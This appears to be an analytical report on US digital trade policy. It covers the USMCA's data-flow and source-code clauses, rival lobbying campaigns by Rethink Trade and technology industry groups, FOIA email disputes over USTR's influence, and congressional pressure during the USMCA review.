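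A more likely route would begin with a complaint from Canada or Mexico. Even if that country won and retaliated with tariffs, the state law would stay in force, although federal officials might press the state to change it. In the USMCA's first five years, neither country took the United States to a panel over a technology law.

### The papers on data rules

Rethink Trade addressed data in a February 2025 briefing paper, which it announced in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Must Choose Between Big Tech and U.S. Sovereignty*. In May 2026, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published a later version, *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026). This version compares the USMCA with agreements made by Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and by the EU and New Zealand.

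| | USMCA | Mercosur | EU–New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Do not prohibit or restrict business transfers | Allow business transfers | Do not use listed methods of keeping data local |
| Transfers covered | To any country | To any country | Between the parties |
| Local computing requirements | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Public policy exception for transfers | Must pass a necessity test | No necessity test | WTO-style general exceptions |
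| Separate privacy exception | No | No | Yes, for measures a party "deems appropriate" |

The comparison supports their conclusion that the USMCA leaves governments the least freedom over data transfers. It also shows that a country can accept digital trade rules and still protect its privacy law. However, Rangel and colleagues point out that the EU's privacy exception does not protect limits on transfers of non-personal data, which developers also use to train AI models.

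Rangel and colleagues' argument about AI depends on a broad reading of the word "restrict". In a 2012 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body described a restriction as something with "a limiting effect". From this, they infer that companies could challenge laws that require them to share data with competitors, or orders to delete AI models built on unlawfully obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission issued such a deletion order in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition models on its customers' pictures.

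The deletion example is unconvincing because a deletion order punishes the misuse of data, whether or not the data crosses a border, and any effect on transfers is incidental. The data-sharing example is more plausible, since the US Chamber of Commerce has already criticised the EU's Data Act as a restriction on data flows, according to Rangel and colleagues. But the Chamber was not making a legal claim under a rule like the USMCA clause, because no treaty between the EU and the United States contains that clause.

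Some of the paper's American examples are also weaker than they look. Rangel and colleagues cite rules that make cloud contractors keep government data in the United States, but the USMCA chapter excludes government procurement and information held on a government's behalf. They cite the 2024 law that stops data brokers from sending sensitive data to foreign adversaries, but they say US trade agreements since 2003 have let each country judge its own security needs. Their warning about that law applies to the 2019 proposal for a digital agreement at the WTO, where the security exception is much narrower.

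### How far the exceptions help

The industry's allies say the exceptions are enough. *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says the USMCA's rules on data and algorithms have a "clear public policy exception". Only the data flow clause has an exception worded that way. The source code clause has the narrower exception for specific investigations, and a government that cannot use it must rely on the general exception.

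The Chamber warned in 2023 that abandoning digital trade rules would hurt American businesses "of all sizes and sectors", according to RealClearMarkets' *The Biden Administration Stands Down to WTO Protectionism* (2023). The opinion piece adds that the rules pose "no risk to legitimate government regulation". That claim is too strong, given what Irion's documents show about the AI Act. CCIA's *Responding to the Myths Holding Back U.S. Action on Digital Trade* (2024) calls it a myth that such rules undermine privacy. The USMCA partly supports CCIA's view, because it requires each member to have a legal framework that protects personal information. But a privacy law that limits data transfers abroad would still have to pass the necessity test.

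Rangel and colleagues reply for Rethink Trade that governments have failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions since 1995. Rangel produced the count, which covers the exceptions in the WTO's agreements on goods and services, in a 2022 paper for Public Citizen. Many of the attempts failed because a tribunal did not accept that the measure was necessary.

The count shows that the tests are hard to pass, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating an AI law's chances. It includes only measures that another government chose to challenge, and countries tend to bring cases they expect to win. Some of the failed defences were also weak, such as China's claim that conservation and health justified its limits on exports of industrial raw materials.

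A government whose defence fails does not always have to drop the policy either. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a US ban on shrimp caught without protecting sea turtles served conservation, but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States changed how it applied the ban and won a second case in 2001.

In a dispute over AI, the outcome of the necessity test would probably depend on whether a regulator could get the same protection without seeing the code. The EU has a good defense, because its regulators must try tests and documents before asking for code. A government that demanded every developer's code in advance would have to explain why testing the finished system was not enough.

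### Would the rules rebound on American law?

Wallach's warning that digital trade rules would "boomerang" on the United States depends on both sides accepting the same obligations, as they do under the USMCA. Rangel and colleagues identify one other US agreement with similarly broad data rules, a deal with Japan.

The source code clause would restrict regulators in the United States less than the warning implies. It protects only software owned by a person of another member country, so Texas could demand code from an American company without breaching it. If the company's Canadian or Mexican subsidiary owned the software, the clause would protect it, but Canada or Mexico would still have to decide that the case was worth bringing.

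The Trump administration's deals with Malaysia and Cambodia do not fit the warning. Rangel and colleagues acknowledge that the data flow obligations bind only the partner countries, and they take this as a sign that US officials are wary of limiting their own power to regulate. The terms do not restrict American states, and Malaysia's promise on source code limits only Malaysian regulators.

The boomerang argument is still relevant to the USMCA, which the three governments are reviewing. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026) from ICPA, a trade compliance association, found that no change to the digital chapter had taken legal effect as of 18 October 2026.

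## Lobbying records, filings and allies

In October 2023 USTR withdrew US support at the WTO for proposed binding rules to keep data moving across borders, limit data localization and protect source code from forced disclosure. That autumn it also paused talks on the digital chapter of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't* (Saeed, 2024) reports that a US official defended the change by citing the government's right to regulate for the public good and a need to curb anticompetitive conduct online. Saeed, a former American diplomat, replies that such agreements already leave governments room to regulate.

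The decision split Congress. Thirty-two senators from both parties asked the White House to reverse course, as the House Oversight Committee (2024) later noted. According to the Hinrich Foundation (2024), 50 members of Congress wrote to Tai and two antitrust officials with concerns early in 2024, and 88 others wrote to support her. Objections also came from outside industry. Duncan and Joyce (2024), two House critics of the withdrawal, quoted a warning from the democracy group Freedom House that the move would "fragment the internet" and "embolden authoritarian governments".

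### Two sets of emails

Each side accuses the other of having captured USTR, and each relies on emails that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the case against the industry five months before the withdrawal, in her office's *Big Tech's Big Con* (2023). She argued that technology companies hired former trade officials and used their contacts to get "backdoor access" to USTR and the Commerce Department. Most of the emails in the report came from Demand Progress, a progressive coalition that had requested them, according to The American Prospect. In one exchange from August 2021, according to Vixio's *US Bigtech Messed Up With EU Digital Markets Act*, Tai approached Google's Karan Bhatia, a former deputy US trade representative, for his views on Europe's proposals for digital markets, and Bhatia suggested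 a meeting.

Warren wanted USTR to publish the Indo-Pacific texts and disclose its outside contacts, including informal ones, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *‘Big Tech’s’ Access to USTR Challenged*. Such a disclosure rule would also have covered the contacts for which the Chamber of Commerce later attacked Rethink Trade.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed five requests for records in December 2023. By the end of January, USTR had answered two, with visitor logs and with emails from Rethink Trade, Public Citizen and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) concluded that these groups had a "privileged relationship" with senior officials, and that USTR had reversed its digital policy "at the direction of Rethink Trade".

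Its main exhibit is a memo about the Indo-Pacific talks that Wallach sent to Tai on 19 January 2023. The memo covers the five provisions in earlier US digital trade rules that Wallach considered most problematic. She proposed rewording the three on discrimination, data flows and the location of computing facilities, and dropping the two that shield online platforms from liability and keep source code secret. Using a dataset from the universities of Lucerne and Bern, she counted secrecy guarantees for source code in only 11 of 181 agreements with digital trade or e-commerce terms. Her version of the ban on discrimination would require proof that a government meant to protect its own products, so a law would not count as discriminatory just because it fell hardest on large companies. In the covering email, she told Tai that some academics and civil society groups were unhappy with her approach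 because they wanted to start afresh.

Wallach discussed the memo with USTR officials on 16 February. Six days later she urged them not to submit their draft "as-is" and sent new wording for the clause on discrimination.

### The Signal allegation

The Chamber put most emphasis on an email of 27 February 2023, in which a Rethink Trade employee tried to arrange a meeting. The employee told USTR that Wallach and Heather Hurlburt, Tai's chief of staff, had "chatted over Signal this weekend" and that Hurlburt had suggested the middle of the week. Signal is an encrypted messaging app. The Chamber said the records referred to a channel for "off the books" communications, but that phrase is the Chamber's and does not appear in the email. The email does not show what the two discussed apart from the proposed meeting.

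The Chamber suggested that USTR had broken the Presidential Records Act, which requires staff to copy or forward official messages from private accounts within 20 days. This was probably the wrong law, because it excludes the records of agencies covered by the Freedom of Information Act, and the Chamber had just used that act to get USTR's emails. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, relied instead on the Federal Records Act, which has a similar rule. Whether Hurlburt broke that rule depends on what the messages said and whether she kept a copy.

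Comer asked for the messages in March 2024, and the House Oversight Committee repeated the request in May. USTR staff replied that the agency had not identified any such record, according to a committee letter of 11 July. This leaves open whether the messages should have been preserved. Comer also told five groups, including Public Citizen and Rethink Trade's parent organisation, to keep their communications with USTR, according to Inside Trade's *Comer*. He sought an interview with a USTR official involved in the WTO talks, but the committee complained that the agency had not scheduled one. No public finding of a violation appears to have followed.

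### Access and influence

The emails show that both sides could reach senior trade officials, but not which side had more access, because Warren's emails cover the industry's contacts and those released by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cover the contacts of the industry's critics. A speakers' list in the Chamber's release, for a USTR listening session on 3 March 2023, includes the Chamber, the National Association of Manufacturers and the software group BSA alongside Rethink Trade and Public Citizen.

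A private meeting about a draft is worth more than a few minutes at a listening session, however, and some of the emails show unusual closeness. Elizabeth Baltzan, a senior adviser to Tai and a former fellow of the Open Markets Institute, sent its director the unpublished text of a speech and asked him to "keep close".

The Chamber's claim that Rethink Trade directed the reversal is much harder to support. Tai had already called for a new approach to digital trade in a 2021 speech, which Wallach cites in her memo. USTR also appears to have been slow to make the changes Rethink Trade wanted. It circulated a draft Indo-Pacific text in February 2023, after receiving the memo, and on 10 March Wallach forwarded Tai a letter from privacy and other groups complaining that the draft still contained "problematic terms".

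Others were pressing USTR too. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department wrote to it on 22 March 2023 about the competition and digital provisions of the Indo-Pacific talks, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Saeed, who opposed the reversal, blames it on President Biden's antitrust agenda, encouraged by progressives in Congress, and does not mention Rethink Trade. Wallach most likely gave detailed arguments and treaty language to officials who were already inclined to agree with her. This may have affected the timing or details of the reversal, but the emails cannot show how much.

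Warren's account has a similar weakness. *New Investigative Report from Senator Warren Reveals Big Tech’s Insider Influence* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023) says the companies had "unparalleled access". Five months later, they lost the decision that mattered most to them, although their access may have delayed it.

### From an industry filing to a listing

The same caution applies to the filings that companies send USTR for the NTE report. In October 2022 CCIA told USTR that Canada's Online News Act, then still a bill, targeted two US companies and conflicted with several articles of the USMCA and with WTO copyright obligations. USTR listed the measure in its 2023 report.

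CCIA filed again for the 2024 edition, but USTR left the Canadian law out and did not restore it until 2025. Canada had enacted the bill before USTR dropped it, so CCIA's grounds for complaint had become stronger. The industry's filings supply USTR with complaints, but the agency decides which ones to adopt according to its own policy. Even a close match between a filing and an entry would not prove that the filing caused the entry, since USTR has other sources.

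### Rethink Trade's filings and those of its allies

Rethink Trade's part in USTR's formal proceedings in 2024 and 2025 is clearest in the USMCA review. USTR lists Wallach among the witnesses at its hearing on 3 December 2025. Technology was only part of the group's interest in the agreement. In a report that September on how the USMCA enforces workers' rights, it called for an independent body to run the investigations, according to Asenso (2025) in *Rethink Trade calls for independent body to steer RRM investigations*.

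In the NTE proceedings, the filings that best represent the campaign's position come from Public Citizen, where Wallach and Rangel used to work. In its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, Public Citizen asked the agency to leave privacy, competition, AI and online safety laws out of the 2026 edition and to limit the report to "actual trade policies, such as tariffs, quotas, or import licensing schemes". But in the same filing it asked USTR to pay more attention to foreign governments' failures on labour and the environment, and singled out a Kenyan law that it said would shield US technology companies from workers' claims in Kenyan courts. Public Citizen's real test is therefore whether a policy serves the public interest, since the Kenyan law is neither a tariff nor a quota.

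The group also publishes Public Citizen's *Map*, which presents the technology industry as pushing President Trump to undermine hundreds of laws in more than 60 countries. The map is useful for finding what companies have asked for, but it is not a list of what the US government has demanded, as the Canadian example shows.

The Digital Trade Alliance contributed its catalogue of the 2025 report. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, backed the cause in 2023, warning that source code clauses could prevent continuous monitoring of AI systems. Its analysis draws on Rethink Trade's publications, including a submission on the Indo-Pacific talks that was not yet public, so it adds support but little independent evidence.

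Some businesses take the same side for commercial reasons. The Coalition for App Fairness, whose members include Spotify and Epic Games, wrote to Tai in January 2023 to oppose using the USMCA's discrimination language in the Indo-Pacific deal. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, signed a letter defending the DMA in 2025. These companies depend on app stores and platforms that the largest firms control, and competition laws like the DMA could lower their costs. They have less reason to support the strict privacy or AI rules that consumer groups want, since those would also apply to start-ups, so the alliance is firmer on competition law than on AI.

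### Congress

Warren has continued to press the issue since the change of administration, writing to the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and Greer about the tariff talks in May 2025. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *ICYMI* (2025) notes that USTR had posted a list of "10 unfair digital trade practices" the month before that included the DMA. In 2026 she wrote a letter about Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI that had generated millions of sexually explicit deepfakes. She argued that the countries that acted against Grok could do so because of the online safety laws that the administration was attacking in trade talks, according to PYMNTS's *Sen Warren Accuses White House of Using Tariffs to Help Big Tech*.

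The best evidence of Rethink Trade's influence is a letter from 17 House members, led by Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat. On 3 November 2025, they asked Greer to remove the USMCA's source code clause and rewrite its rules on discrimination and data, and they attached replacement text (Members of Congress, 2025). One footnote says that a law does not break the discrimination rule "merely because" it affects foreign and domestic products differently, repeating almost word for word a sentence that Wallach had proposed to Tai nearly three years earlier. The text also requires proof of intent and excludes online platforms from the definition of a digital product, as Wallach had proposed.

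The members chose a different approach to data from the one in Wallach's memo. They would ban four ways of keeping data within a country, but allow exceptions for any legitimate public policy, without a necessity test. They would also presume that a government's measure qualifies for the exception unless someone shows otherwise. Under the existing rules, a government that relies on an exception normally has to prove that it applies.

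Rethink Trade (2025) publicised comments by 105 House Democrats, led by Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, that covered workers, farmers and small businesses.

In July 2026 Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to Greer about source code, citing two Rethink Trade reports and Wallach's Compact article. They asked whether officials had promised source code secrecy in return for donations to Trump's campaign, his inauguration or the new White House ballroom (Office of Representative Schakowsky, 2026). The lawmakers gave no evidence of such a deal and asked for answers by 5 August.

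### The opposing coalition

The opposing coalition is larger and better established. TechNet, which represents technology executives, led the 2024 memorandum to Congress that the Business Roundtable, the Chamber and a dozen other associations joined. The memorandum counted at least 80 digital measures that USTR had dropped that year. In July 2025 ITIF organised a letter with 16 cosigners, most of whom signed as individuals, asking the administration to put "non-tariff attacks" on the agenda of its trade talks. ITIF's *Letter to the Trump Administration Regarding Non-Tariff Attacks on US Tech Firms* defines these as policies that governments present as ordinary regulation but design to weaken or extract money from leading American companies. It cites nearly $6.7 billion in EU fines on large US technology firms in 2024, though that total does not show that the EU fined them because they were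 American. ITIF accepts that countries may regulate technology if they treat all competitors evenly, so it and Rethink Trade disagree largely about which laws do that.

### The USMCA review

Both coalitions brought their demands to the USMCA review. The agreement requires the three governments to meet after six years and decide whether to extend it beyond 2036. USTR asked for comments in September 2025, held its hearing in December and had to report to Congress by 2 January 2026, ahead of the joint review on 1 July.

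Hardly anyone asked to end the USMCA. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm that followed the hearing, found broad support for preserving it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record before the hearing on the USMCA* (2026) cites support from more than 500 business and farm organisations. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025) asked for another 16-year term. The technology dispute is over what the digital chapter should say if the agreement continues.

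Business groups and their allies want to keep the chapter or build on it. CSIS's *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* argued for keeping it, and ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* (2025) urged USTR to use a renewed USMCA as the template for later digital agreements. Public Citizen reviewed the technology industry's submissions and concluded in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* that companies wanted to expand the rules, including those that limit what governments can ask about AI. At the hearing, Public Citizen (2025) called for removing provisions that protect online platforms from liability or that undermine competition policy and taxes on large digital companies.

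These demands competed with many others. Holland & Knight's summary of the hearing emphasises Chinese goods entering through Canada and Mexico, which worried carmakers and the steel, aluminium and timber industries. A government that wanted concessions on those subjects could give up its position on digital rules to get them, whether it favoured or opposed such rules.

By mid-October 2026, neither side had won and no change to the digital chapter had taken effect. Warren and Schakowsky were still writing about a possible revised agreement three weeks after the July date. Delay favours the industry because the existing chapter stays in force until 2036 unless all three governments agree to amend it or one of them withdraws.
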